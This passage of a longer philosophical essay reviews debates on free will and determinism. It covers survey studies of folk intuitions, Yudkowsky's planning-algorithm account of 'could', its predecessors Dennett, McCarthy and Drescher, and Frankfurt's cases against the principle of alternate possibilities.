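People who call Jeremy free may not have accepted that his world is deterministic. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues gave 1,296 Americans either the supercomputer story or the story of the universe that keeps restarting, with a person or a robot as the main character. The participants, all of whom had passed a comprehension check, then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate the chance that Jeremy or the robot would do something other than what the supercomputer had predicted or what happened in all the other runs of the universe.

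In a deterministic world the correct chance is 0, but half of the people who read about a particular act gave a higher number, as did 64% of those who read an abstract version. These people were much more willing to attribute free will than those who answered 0 (52% versus 27% in the particular cases and 45% versus 13% in the abstract ones). Among people who answered 0 after reading about a human being, only 39% said that he was free.

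A compatibilist can object that these participants meant only that Jeremy might have acted differently if something earlier had been different. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues reply that this is just as true of the robot, yet people gave the robot a lower chance of departing from the prediction. This is a good reply, but some of the non-zero answers may still express doubt about the computer rather than a belief in undetermined choices, since 77% of those who read the supercomputer story about a particular act thought the scenario impossible. In the other story, which needs no predictor, fewer people thought the scenario impossible and fewer added chance to it.

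It seems that a sizeable minority of people really think free will is compatible with determinism, but fewer than the 2005 majorities suggested. Yudkowsky expected determinism to clash with people's sense of having options, but many seem to avoid the clash by assuming, without saying so, that Jeremy's actions are not fully determined.

### What people mean by "could have"

The evidence about the phrase "if I wanted" is divided, and the results depend much on whether researchers ask about words or about experience. In 2004 Nahmias and three colleagues asked people to remember a hard decision and say what they had in mind when they thought "I could have chosen otherwise". Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves report in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* that 62% chose the answer that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires or the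 considerations that came to mind. Another 35% thought they could have chosen otherwise with everything at that moment exactly the same. This clearly supports a conditional meaning, though not quite Yudkowsky's, since he asks what would follow from a different choice and this answer is about what would have led to one.

Deery, Bedke and Nichols, in *Phenomenal Abilities*, asked instead about the experience of being able to do otherwise. They described determinism, without using the word, as the idea that earlier events fully cause everything, including people's decisions. Across a series of studies, participants judged that the experience did not fit with determinism, whether the decision was past or present, real or imagined, or morally important or trivial. The only exception was when the question was explicitly about ignorance, where participants saw no conflict between determinism and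 not knowing what the future holds.

This exception is a problem for the view that the feeling of freedom is only uncertainty about what one will do, because people evidently treat the two differently. Yudkowsky's account avoids this problem because it explains the feeling by reachability as well as uncertainty. But he also thinks the feeling is usually accurate, and if people experience their choices as undetermined, then in a deterministic world the feeling is wrong. He could reply that participants were giving a theory about their experience, and that his account predicts this theory because it holds that people mistake a planner's label for a physical possibility. That reply is fair, but if his account can explain both a conditional answer and an unconditional one, questionnaires of this kind can't provide much support for it either.

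*Is Agentive Experience Compatible with Determinism* (2015) argues that one part of our experience of choosing would be false if determinism were true, while another would normally still be accurate. People do endorse both ideas when given the chance. On a questionnaire that Deery and two other colleagues published in 2015, average agreement was 5.06 with conditional statements (for example, that I might have taken the job in Chicago, but only if I had had different thoughts or desires) and 4.27 with unconditional ones. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves object that someone could agree with the conditional statements while assuming that those different thoughts were really possible at the time.

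To remove that loophole, they described the two abilities in detail to 257 people. In one story, Jim takes his dog for a walk but could have acted differently with everything before his decision exactly the same. In the other, he could have acted differently only if something earlier had been different. On a scale from 1 to 7, free will ratings averaged about 6.2 for the first story and 3.0 for the second, and moral responsibility ratings averaged 6.1 and 3.7. The researchers conclude that the second, conditional ability is not enough for what most people call free will.

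The gap is huge, but the second story contains much more than a conditional ability. It compares Jim's universe to a train moving down the tracks, says that only one choice is "genuinely open" to him, and adds that he is "not the only deciding factor" in what he does. A compatibilist would dispute the claim about openness, and the phrase about deciding factors encourages readers to picture Jim and the rest of the universe as competitors. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves anticipated this objection and reply that their wording follows from determinism. It does if "open" means open with the whole past held fixed, but compatibilists reject that reading. The low ratings therefore don't show how people would judge Jim if they had read only that he would have stayed at home had he chosen to.

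Together, these studies are evidence that Yudkowsky's translation is not a complete account of what people think they experience, though it may still be one of the things people mean when they say "could".

### Whether the mind lists options as a planner does

In 2005, two thirds of the students said that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 8 of 21 said that he could have chosen not to save the child. If "could" meant only "would if he chose to", he could have left the child in the building just as surely as he could have left the bank alone. The difference may be partly due to chance, because the samples were small, and the jogging case, where 6 of 14 said that he could have stayed at home, fits no obvious pattern. Still, later work suggests that people are slower to see an alternative as possible when it is a bad one.

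Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman reported in 2017 that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than people who had time to reflect. For example, someone answering in a hurry may well say that a stranded traveller with no money can't sneak onto a train, even though nothing physical would stop her. In a 2019 review with Adam Morris, they argued that people by default think of only a small set of options that are likely or worth considering.

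Yudkowsky's planner starts ranking actions only after it has labelled them as possible. If the badness of an act already affects whether it seems possible at first glance, evaluation begins earlier. This would also help explain where people's options come from, which his account leaves open. Most people would be like Nora, who never thinks of slashing her neighbours' tyres.

The finding supports Yudkowsky's broader idea that our sense of possibility comes from the mental processes we use to choose. A mind that only estimated what physics allows would have no reason to treat fare-dodging as impossible. But the finding counts against the idea that people choose by a plain forward search. A less interesting explanation is that "you can't" often means "you mustn't", and people in a hurry may answer whether an act is allowed instead of whether it is possible. Judging what a character in a story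 could do also differs from deliberating about what to do oneself.

In a 2004 study that Nichols and Knobe describe, children and adults were asked about a pot of water coming to the boil and a girl stealing a candy bar. They said whether each event had to happen, given that everything up to then was the same. Both age groups were more likely to say that the water had to boil than that the girl had to steal. The belief that choices are exempt from ordinary causation therefore appears early in life and without training in philosophy.

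Tamar Kushnir and colleagues found that four-year-olds and six-year-olds both understood that a person can choose to do something else in simple cases and can't choose to break the laws of physics. But the four-year-olds were more likely to deny that someone could act against her own desires, for instance by turning down a treat she wanted. A planner's label doesn't depend on desire, so if children read off that label, four-year-olds should recognize this possibility as easily as six-year-olds do. Either the label is not there at first or children have to learn to separate it from what they want. We can't tell which from children's answers, because they show what a child concludes but not the search, if any, that led to it.

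## How much was new: Dennett, McCarthy and Drescher

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, then one of LessWrong's most active writers, told the site's readers that their philosophy was less original than they thought. He placed it in the tradition of W. V. Quine, the Harvard philosopher who wanted philosophy to be continuous with science. He thought they agreed with Quine, among other things, that nobody has libertarian free will.

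Yudkowsky replied that rejecting libertarian free will was like doing grade-school arithmetic. He thought the interesting work came next, when one had to explain which algorithm in the brain would make people argue about free will at all. He had seen only one other person do this kind of work, the AI researcher Gary Drescher, though he had heard rumours that Daniel Dennett had also done it in books Yudkowsky hadn't read.

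One commenter pointed out that Dennett was a leader of mainstream philosophy, so Muehlhauser had won the argument if the rumours were true. The rumours were largely true, since Dennett had published much of the account by 1984. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had also stated its central idea in a paper he worked on between 2002 and 2005.

### Dennett on what people want free will for

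In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), Dennett asked what people want free will for, and whether determinism would take it away. He thought much of the fear of determinism comes from picturing a rival agent, such as an invisible jailer, a puppeteer or a scheming neurosurgeon. Yudkowsky's Determinator is another of these imaginary agents. But the past is not an agent. Someone flying a model plane by radio watches the plane and corrects its course, and nothing in the distant past could do this to the woman at the orphanage.

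In the book, Dennett also considers how to design a good deliberator. A robot that plans has to separate what it can treat as settled from what depends on it. It can't treat its own decision as settled, because it hasn't made it yet, so it has to treat several futures as open even if its workings are deterministic. Dennett therefore gave a large part of Yudkowsky's account 24 years earlier, but he did not supply the search procedure, with its starting state and its growing set of reachable states.

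Dennett went further in "I Could Not Have Done Otherwise – So What?", also from 1984, where he denied that responsibility requires alternatives. He argued that Martin Luther was not trying to escape blame when he said he could do no other. Dennett added that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, and that this would not make his refusal any less his own. Yudkowsky would say that Dennett *could* do it, since the actions are available and would have their usual effects if he chose them. So the two agree about determinism but disagree about what "could" means in such cases.

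### Two chess programs

Dennett worked out his own sense of "could" with Christopher Taylor in a 2002 paper. The revised version, *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), models a possible world as a function that assigns 1 to each point of space and time that contains matter and 0 to each point that doesn't. Something could have happened if it happens in at least one world in some set *X*. Incompatibilists include in *X* only worlds exactly like ours up to the moment of action. Taylor and Dennett think *X* should also include worlds that differ slightly.

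Their example comes from J. L. Austin, who missed a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. Austin thought that further experiments might confirm this. Dennett noted in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017) that no experiment could repeat the conditions exactly. If Austin sank nine of his next ten putts, almost everyone would agree that he could have made the first, even though the grass was a little drier each time. An ability has to persist when conditions vary. For example, a car doing 60 miles an hour can also do 80, but only if the driver presses the accelerator further.

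Taylor and Dennett also compare a deterministic world to a computer on which two chess programs, A and B, play each other repeatedly. The games differ because the programs sometimes consult a pseudo-random number generator, but the generator is deterministic too, so restarting the machine produces the same games in the same order. Suppose A wins nearly all of them. Saying that the machine's starting state determined this doesn't explain why A wins, because it would be equally true if B had won. The explanation has to come from how the programs work. For example, A might look further ahead.

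Suppose that both programs are deterministic and A loses a game it would have saved by castling, a move that brings the king to safety. If we replay exactly that game, A will never castle. But if A castles in many of the games where we change the pseudo-random digits or move an unimportant pawn, it could have castled in the original game. If B's programmer forgot to include castling, B could not have castled, because it won't castle in any of the variations.

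Unlike Yudkowsky's label, this test separates Luke, whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors, from Nora, who prefers her book. In some slightly different versions of today, a friend telephones and Nora goes out, but Luke stays in whoever calls. However, the result depends on the choice of *X*. Taylor and Dennett concede that if Austin were a hopeless golfer, a very wide *X* would include worlds where he had taken years of lessons, and he would then count as able to hole the putt. In the same way, a wide *X* would include worlds where Luke has had successful therapy. They regard the vagueness about how wide *X* should be as part of how people think about what might have been.

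They also claim that real randomness would add no worthwhile abilities. A critical essay, Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, replies that a fast enough computer could reconstruct a pseudo-random generator from its output, which is why codes based on quantum randomness are safer. Real randomness does help against an opponent who is trying to predict you, but it doesn't make a choice any more your own.

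In Taylor and Dennett's own diagnosis, incompatibilism often comes from confusing two relations between cause and effect. If Betty trips Arthur, her act was *sufficient* for his fall if he falls in every similar world where she trips him, and *necessary* if he falls only in those worlds. Determinism implies that the exact state of the world a thousand years ago was sufficient for the rescue at the orphanage. But that state may not have been necessary, since the woman might still have run in if it had been very slightly different, whereas she would not have run in without her sympathy. This difference is a good reason to credit her with the rescue, but it doesn't refute van Inwagen, who needs only the claim that the past and the laws were sufficient.

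### Determined but not inevitable

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argued that an event can be determined without being inevitable. He used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next step. If exactly three are on, it will be on. With any other number, it will be off. The rule and the starting pattern fix everything that follows.

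Some patterns nevertheless behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells travels across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. People who design patterns for the game think about how to protect them from such collisions, and they rarely think about single cells. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, sets out the argument Dennett draws from this, which runs roughly as follows:

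1. In some deterministic worlds, avoiders avoid harms.
2. Whatever something avoids is avoidable, and so not inevitable.
3. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
4. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett argues that people can avoid things in a deterministic world, against the objection that real avoidance would have to change what was going to happen. In his example, you see a baseball coming and duck. The ball was never really going to hit you, because its approach caused you to duck, but you still avoided it. Yudkowsky gives a similar answer in *Timeless Control* when he says that people determine the future without changing it.

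Steward's better objection is that an incompatibilist who calls everything inevitable means everything that *happens*. If you duck a ball, the hit never happens, so the fact that it was avoidable is not a counterexample. Dennett has to show that your ducking was not inevitable, which requires that you could have been hit. He can say that you could have been hit in worlds slightly different from ours, but determinism, as he defines it, says that only one future is physically possible from exactly this starting point. Steward concludes that Dennett's argument supports at best a much weaker version of what he wanted to show.

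Still, the argument works against fatalism. Determinism doesn't make it pointless to duck, and the Game of Life illustrates this vividly. Chrysippus had made much the same point about calling the doctor.

### The charge that Dennett changed the subject

Fischer (2003), reviewing *Freedom Evolves*, agreed with Dennett that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism and consists in a kind of sensitivity to reasons. But he complained that Dennett dismissed the libertarian's concern instead of answering it. Dennett had said that no serious investigator of possibility asks what would happen in exactly the same circumstances. Fischer replied that people deciding what to do naturally picture several paths leading from one fixed past, and that a benefit at the end of a path matters to their decision only if they can reach it from where they are.

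Yudkowsky's account is more useful than Dennett's here because it explains why Fischer's picture comes so naturally. A forward search branches from a single state, but that state is a rough description that leaves out most of what is going on in the planner's brain, and many exact pasts fit it. People may picture one fixed past because their planning starts from one *description* of it. Neither Yudkowsky nor Fischer makes this point, and an incompatibilist could accept it and still maintain that freedom requires the exact past to leave the choice open.

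Other critics were harsher. Logos' *Daniel Dennett's Choice*, a review of the same book, called Dennett's method a bait and switch. It quoted his admission that his version lacks properties that tradition gives free will, and his comment, "So much the worse for tradition". The writer Sam Harris similarly objected that the free will that compatibilists defend is not what most people feel they have.

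In his reply to Harris, Dennett first questioned whether Harris knew what most people feel, and pointed to the 2005 study of Jeremy and the supercomputer. Later experiments have much weakened that answer. His second answer does not depend on surveys. People once thought of the sun as a bright thing that circles the earth. When they learned that it doesn't, they did not conclude that there was no sun. Scientists have likewise corrected what people thought about belief, memory and colour, but kept the words.

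The comparison is fair only if enough of free will is left after the correction. The sun was still visible after people corrected their beliefs about it, but when they stopped believing in spells, they concluded that there were no witches, even though the women accused of witchcraft had been real. Free will resembles the sun if what matters about it is control and sensitivity to reasons. It is more like witchcraft if its main role was to make people deserve to suffer for what they did. Dennett gave up what he called absolute responsibility and defended a milder kind that still justifies praise and punishment.

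These criticisms were aimed at Dennett, but the charge of changing the subject also applies to Yudkowsky's claim that he has free will "appropriately defined". It applies less to his explanation of why people feel free, because that is about the ordinary belief and does not replace it.

Dennett also disagreed with something close to requiredism, holding that free will needs neither determinism nor indeterminism. Suppose a space pirate will destroy the world unless you answer three questions correctly, and a random quantum event determines whether you must press a button with your finger or a pedal with your foot. Nobody can predict your movements, but if you answer correctly, you still save the world by knowing the answers. Yudkowsky could accept this, because the connection between your knowledge and your answers is one of the "patches" of determinism he asks for.

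### McCarthy's robots

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes defined "can" in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They modelled the world as a system of interacting finite automata, machines with a limited number of states that change state according to the signals they receive. To find out what one of these machines can do, we imagine disconnecting its outputs and sending other signals down the same lines. The machine *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals would bring it about, whatever signals the machine actually sends.

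For example, suppose a controller sends a 0 or a 1 every second to a lamp, which lights up when it first receives a 1. The controller's rules make it send 0 forever, so the lamp will never light up. But the controller can light it, because a single 1 would be enough. So what the controller can do differs from what it will do, even though the whole system is deterministic.

This is very close to Yudkowsky's claim that you could reach a state if some series of actions would lead to it, but McCarthy and Hayes's definition does not require the agent to know about the series. So under their definition, the woman at the orphanage could have got in through the back door even though she never thought of it, whereas Yudkowsky's planner gives that route no label.

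Luke is a problem for McCarthy and Hayes too, because on their account whether he can go outside depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. If his phobia is inside the machine whose outputs we replace, we bypass it, and he can go outside. If we treat the phobia as a separate machine that blocks his signals, he can't. Knowles's proposal to hold everything fixed except the person's will is, in effect, a rule for where to draw that boundary.

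McCarthy returned to the subject three decades later in a paper with the motto "I can, but I won't". McCarthy (2000) argued that useful robots would need a kind of free will and that people would have to design it into them. He added that he would not try to console anyone who found determinism distressing. His longer *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002, revised until 2005) divides a decision into two stages. The agent first works out the possible actions and their consequences, then picks the action with the best consequences and performs it.

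His worked case is "greedy John", who is in situation *S*₀ and can take action *A*₁ or *A*₂:

Result(*A*₁, *S*₀) = *S*₁, and Wealth(John, *S*₁) = $2 million

Result(*A*₂, *S*₀) = *S*₂, and Wealth(John, *S*₂) = $1 million

These lines describe two futures and do not say which will happen, so McCarthy calls them a nondeterministic theory. He then adds that John prefers any situation in which he is richer, that an actor chooses the action whose result the actor prefers, and that the chosen action occurs. From all this it follows that

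Occurs(Does(John, *A*₁), *S*₀).

John was always going to take *A*₁, but the process that led him to it used a theory with two open futures. McCarthy thinks the sensation of free will arises because the mechanism that generates the choices uses a nondeterministic theory, and people can observe in themselves the stage at which it has identified the choices. This is the kind of explanation that Yudkowsky said he had seen only in Drescher. McCarthy had published it before the essays, though he did little to develop it and did not explain why determinism seems to threaten free will.

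McCarthy was more careful than Yudkowsky in some respects. He notes that the results an agent considers are rough descriptions rather than complete states of the world. He also sees that people use "can" in two ways about options they have already rejected, as in "I could do that, but I really can't". He leaves praise and blame aside as a more advanced matter that requires additional theory.

McCarthy held that whether a system has free will depends on its structure as well as its behaviour. A tic-tac-toe program that compares moves has free will, while one that looks up every position in a table does not, even if both always make the same moves. He proposed an experiment to find out whether apes have it. An ape pushes a lever left or right to release a prize, which then bounces off six baffles towards either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 combinations.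 If an ape that has practised on 32 of them succeeds with the other 32 without more trial and error, it is probably predicting where the prize will go. It might instead have picked up a pattern without imagining the bounces, so the test is not conclusive, but Yudkowsky's essays contain no comparable test of his own proposal about people.

Other computer scientists had similar ideas, which seem to come easily to people who work on programs that make decisions. In a 2005 blog post, *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?*, the AI professor David McAllester said that a chess program has options even though its move is determined, since "it could move this pawn" means that the move is legal. A commenter objected that a thrown rock would then have options too. The reply is that a rock does not compare trajectories. Blum and Blum (2022) gave an account of free will for a robot in a deterministic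 world such as the Game of Life, based on the fact that computation takes time.

### Drescher's choice machines

Drescher was the only predecessor Yudkowsky named with confidence. In *Made-Up Minds* (1991), Drescher distinguished situation-action machines from choice machines. A situation-action machine follows rules such as "if something flies at your eye, blink". A choice machine predicts the outcome of each of several actions and picks one according to its preferences. Dennett adopted both terms in *Freedom Evolves*.

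In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher argues that choosing is just what a choice machine does. Saying that the machine did not really choose, because the outcome was already determined, is like saying that an electric motor did not really exert force, because physics had already determined that it would turn. Choosing and exerting force are both physical processes, and determinism does not stop either from happening. Nor does it make choosing futile, since the outcome still depends on the choice.

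The comparison with the motor is an effective reply to people who think determinism makes choice an illusion, but it doesn't help settle whether people deserve blame, because nobody blames a motor. Drescher went further than McCarthy by asking what "would" means when a deterministic machine considers an action it will never take.

### What the essays added

Most of the parts of Yudkowsky's account had appeared in print before 2008.

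| Idea | Earlier version | What the essays add |
|---|---|---|
| Control depends on determinism | Hobart, 1934 | A causal diagram of the mistake people make |
| "Can" is about what one's outputs would bring about | McCarthy and Hayes, 1969 | A search that finds the results and labels them |
| A deliberator has to treat several futures as open | Dennett's *Elbow Room*, 1984; Kapitan, 1986 | A mechanism that would make it do so |
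| A deterministic machine can really choose | McCarthy; Drescher | Very little |
| The feeling of freedom comes from the way a mind generates options | McCarthy | A fuller account, which includes uncertainty and the person's values |
| Determinism seems to rule out choice because "only one future is possible" clashes with the label "reachable" | No close match | The proposal itself |

The last row is Yudkowsky's main contribution. It answers the question he put to Muehlhauser by identifying a process that would make people think determinism and choice conflict. Philosophers had offered other diagnoses, including Kapitan's and the one by Taylor and Dennett. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people believed until fairly recently that arguments for incompatibilism rest on a fairly obvious mistake. Yudkowsky's diagnosis differs in naming a particular step in a particular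 kind of algorithm. It is still a hypothesis, and the experiments on how people think about choice have not tested it directly.

Yudkowsky also combined the parts of the account and explained them to readers with no training in philosophy or logic. He set the problem as homework, which was an unusual way to teach it. He did not simply borrow the ideas, since his 1997 post already contained some of the account, and he said in 2011 that he had not read the Dennett books in question. This is to his credit as a thinker, but the ideas were not new.

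### The complaint of 2012

In 2012 a LessWrong commenter called Thrasymachus objected to the wiki's claim that the site had "fully and completely dissolved" the problem of free will. In Thrasymachus's view, the essays only explained compatibilism, at no more than undergraduate level, without discussing the common objections or engaging with its critics. Since many experts reject compatibilism, Thrasymachus thought the site's readers were much more likely to be overconfident than to have seen what the experts had missed.

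One defender replied that the compatibility of free will and determinism was obvious enough to work out in junior high school, and that Yudkowsky had just expressed it better. The defender also distrusted philosophers' opinions because so many gave what the defender considered the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a smaller sum in a second box. Many philosophers would take both. Thrasymachus answered that specialists knew the argument for leaving the second box and mostly did not accept it.

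Another commenter, a self-described naturalistic libertarian, said that if the solution was compatibilism, Hobbes had found it, and if it was Yudkowsky's particular version, no majority supported it. The defender objected that nobody had called Yudkowsky the inventor of compatibilism. That is true, but in saying so he conceded much of the point about originality.

The same libertarian used an argument much like Kane's against the claim that free will requires determinism. A guest torn between accepting a slice of cake to please her hostess and keeping to her diet will act for a reason either way, even if chance determines which she does. The objection about luck applies to this argument too.

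Thrasymachus was right that the essays neglect the objections. Van Inwagen had published his argument 25 years before them, and the problem of people like Luke was 40 years old. But it is unfair to say that the essays "only explained compatibilism", because they also offer an account of how a planning algorithm produces the feeling of freedom, and a compatibilist need not have any view about that. The defenders would have done better to point to this account than to call the conclusion obvious.

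No academic philosopher appears to have joined the dispute in print, and the essays' influence is easier to find outside the journals. *Why Free Will Is Not an Illusion*, an online essay from Reducing Suffering, describes how its writer read Yudkowsky's posts in the summer of 2008 and tried to fit them into an existing framework, then decided that the framework itself made no sense. Looking back, the writer found the issue as obvious as sixth-grade mathematics.

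## Frankfurt on acting freely without alternatives

Luke cannot go outside, so most people would not blame him for staying in. This fits the common view that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who could not have avoided what he did but seems fully responsible for it. If Frankfurt was right, the meaning of "could" matters less to responsibility than both compatibilists and incompatibilists had supposed.

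Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacked what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Philosophers at the time disagreed about what the principle meant, but hardly any doubted it. Frankfurt wrote decades before Yudkowsky's essays, and the philosophers who replied to him were not discussing those essays.

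### Jones and Black

Frankfurt began with cases in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, we excuse him. But he might take the threat seriously, and be ready to give in to it, and still act only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thought that Jones would then be as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. On this view, a threat excuses someone when it explains why they acted, and the fact that it was too strong to resist isn't enough.

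One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore introduced Black, who leaves him no way out. John Martin Fischer's version of the case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) quotes, runs as follows:

1. Black, a neurosurgeon, wants Jones to vote Republican and has secretly put a device in his brain.
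2. If Jones shows any inclination to decide on the Democrat, the device will make him decide to vote Republican, and he will vote that way.
3. Jones decides on his own to vote Republican, and does. The device only monitors him.
4. So Jones could not have decided or voted otherwise.
5. But he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without the device.
6. So responsibility does not require alternatives.

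Locke had described a similar case, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. He can't leave, but he could decide to try the door, so a defender of the principle can say that he is responsible only for his decision to stay. In Frankfurt's case, Black would also stop the agent from deciding otherwise.

Frankfurt argues that a fact can't excuse an act if it played no part in producing it. Without the device, Jones would have voted the same way for the same reasons. When people say they couldn't help what they did, we normally assume they are telling us why they did it, so Jones would be misleading us if he said this.

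Frankfurt proposed a new principle, that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. The word "only" is meant to keep the principle consistent with compatibilism. If determinism is true and rules out alternatives, then in a sense everyone acts as they do because they could not do otherwise. But they may also act that way because it is what they really want.

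### The dilemma about Black's warning sign

Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide so that he knows when to step in. Frankfurt suggested in a footnote that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet each built a dilemma on the need for such a sign. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something earlier has determined his decision, and a libertarian will not agree that he is responsible for it. If the sign doesn't guarantee this, Jones could still have decided the other way after it appeared, so he had an alternative.

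In his reply, Fischer accepts that the sign guarantees the decision and doesn't assume that Jones is responsible. Imagine a twin whose vote has the same causes as Jones's but who has no device in his brain. Since the device did nothing, we should judge the two men alike. So if Jones isn't responsible, the device that closed off his alternatives can't be the reason. The weakness is that an incompatibilist thinks the twin has no alternatives either, because his vote is determined. The comparison then shows that the device is irrelevant to responsibility, but leaves open whether responsibility requires alternatives.

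Derk Pereboom instead designed a case in which no earlier event determines the decision. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first came to mind. One might occur to him at any moment, but it might not change his mind. A device in his brain will make him cheat if such a reason occurs to him. None does, so the device does nothing and he cheats on his own. But he could not have chosen to be honest without first setting off the device. A defender of the principle can reply that Joe could and should have thought harder about whether he was doing wrong.

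The dilemma is a serious obstacle to persuading libertarians, but Yudkowsky can't use it against Frankfurt. He already holds that a determined choice can be a person's own, so he has no reason to object when the sign determines what Jones decides.

A defence he could use relies on the idea that "ought" implies "can". If Jones is to blame for his vote, he ought not to have cast it, and if he ought not to have cast it, he must have been able to refrain. Widerker asks what Jones should have done instead. Frankfurt's supporters answer that blame concerns what Jones did and his reasons for doing it, and that both are the same whether or not the device is there. Their answer seems right about our attitude to Jones, but it means giving up a very plausible link between blame and obligation. The defence covers only blame, because someone who does a good deed has done what she ought to do, and so the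 argument does not show that she needed an alternative.

### Responsibility without the ability to do otherwise

Frankfurt's example doesn't prove compatibilism, even if it refutes the principle. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer showed how an incompatibilist could accept the example. Black's device does nothing, but if determinism is true, the past produces Jones's decision, and an incompatibilist can object to that without mentioning alternatives.

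Fischer nevertheless came to defend semicompatibilism, which holds that responsibility is compatible with determinism even if the ability to do otherwise is not. A semicompatibilist can therefore accept van Inwagen's consequence argument. Fischer and Mark Ravizza explained the position with a driving instructor's car that has two sets of controls. Sally, the student, steers right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right anyway. She has what they call guidance control, because she steers the car, but she lacks regulative control, because she couldn't have made it go another way. They think responsibility requires only guidance control.

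On their account, a person has guidance control when the process that produces the act is the person's own and responds to reasons. They have to attribute this responsiveness to the *process*, because Jones himself would vote Republican whatever reasons he had. Given good enough reasons, his ordinary deliberation would have led him to vote for the Democrat if the device had not interfered. If it had interfered, a different process would have produced the vote. The account therefore needs a way to tell one process from another, which is sometimes harder than telling deliberation from a brain implant.

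Van Inwagen also developed an argument that does not mention alternatives. Its premises are that nobody is responsible for the remote past and the laws of nature, and that if nobody is responsible for certain things, nobody is responsible for their inevitable consequences. Ravizza gave a counterexample to the second premise. A soldier sets off an avalanche that destroys an enemy camp, unaware that erosion was about to cause another avalanche that would have destroyed it at the same moment. Nobody is responsible for the erosion, and the camp's destruction was its inevitable consequence, but the soldier is responsible for the destruction. Incompatibilists can answer that this case has two independent causes, whereas in a deterministic world everything the soldier does is a consequence of the past.

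### What Jones's planner gets wrong

On Yudkowsky's account in *Possibility and Could-ness*, Jones's planner labels both votes reachable, meaning that he could cast either one if he wanted to. But if Jones had begun to want to vote for the Democrat, the device would have made him vote Republican. The label is therefore wrong for the Democratic vote, yet Jones still seems responsible for how he voted.

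A defender might try to save the label by appealing to Yudkowsky's description of the algorithm, which works out what would follow from a supposed output. If we suppose that Jones's deliberation got past the device and produced the output "vote for the Democrat", then he votes for the Democrat. But the same reasoning would make Luke able to go outside. It also fails if Black installs a second device that controls Jones's hand. Frankfurt designed the example to be adjustable, so that Black can remove whatever a given theory counts as the ability to do otherwise.

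Jones's feeling of freedom misleads him too, because he wrongly believes that nothing would interfere with either vote. Yudkowsky's definition of free will requires a person to be out of jail, and Jones is in a kind of jail that he doesn't know about. So Yudkowsky has to say either that Jones is responsible without having free will or that this kind of jail doesn't take away free will.

Yudkowsky could give the first answer. In a comment on *The Ultimate Source*, he wrote that he mainly wanted to save the *sensation* of freedom, and that moral responsibility belongs to "a whole different class of arguments". Robin Z, the reader who had called him a classical compatibilist, went further in a comment on *Possibility and Could-ness* and denied that responsibility requires free will at all, arguing that we reasonably hold people responsible for forgetting an important duty. If Yudkowsky gave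 this answer, reachability would still explain how people deliberate and why they feel free, but would no longer be a condition of responsibility. He would have to rely on the other part of his definition, that a person's emotions and morals determine the choice. That part is true of Jones, because it concerns what actually happened.

Yudkowsky could instead reject Frankfurt's conclusion. *Compatibilism and Moral Claimancy* reports that nearly all compatibilists now reject the principle of alternate possibilities, but Kadri Vihvelin is an exception, and in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* she calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad way to defend compatibilism. One defence along her lines is that Jones keeps his general ability to choose the Democrat because the device changes nothing in him unless it acts, just as someone stranded in the wilderness without a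 car still has the ability to drive. This would suit Yudkowsky, whose planner also describes what an agent's own equipment can do. But there is also a plain sense in which the stranded person can't drive, and Frankfurt claims that Jones can be responsible while lacking alternatives in that sense.

Neil Levy raised a different doubt, arguing that if a device can take away Jones's abilities merely by standing ready, a helpful device should be able to give someone abilities in the same way. Such a device might stand ready to suppress Luke's phobia the moment he felt inclined to go out. It seems odd to say that Luke, still terrified and indoors, has gained the ability to leave. Florian Cova replies in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* that Frankfurt's cases succeed even if a device on standby can change a person's abilities.

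Yudkowsky's account may also help Frankfurt explain why the principle, if false, seemed obvious for so long. A planner has to treat several actions as available before it can choose between them, so perhaps people mistake a requirement of deciding for a requirement of responsibility. Nobody seems to have proposed this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the way we excuse people with severe compulsions also supports the principle.

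### The willing and the unwilling addict

Frankfurt's replacement principle depends on what a person "really wanted", a notion he tried to explain in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act the person's *will*. A second-order *volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

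A person can have a second-order desire without having a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, without wanting the craving ever to make him take it.

Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible:

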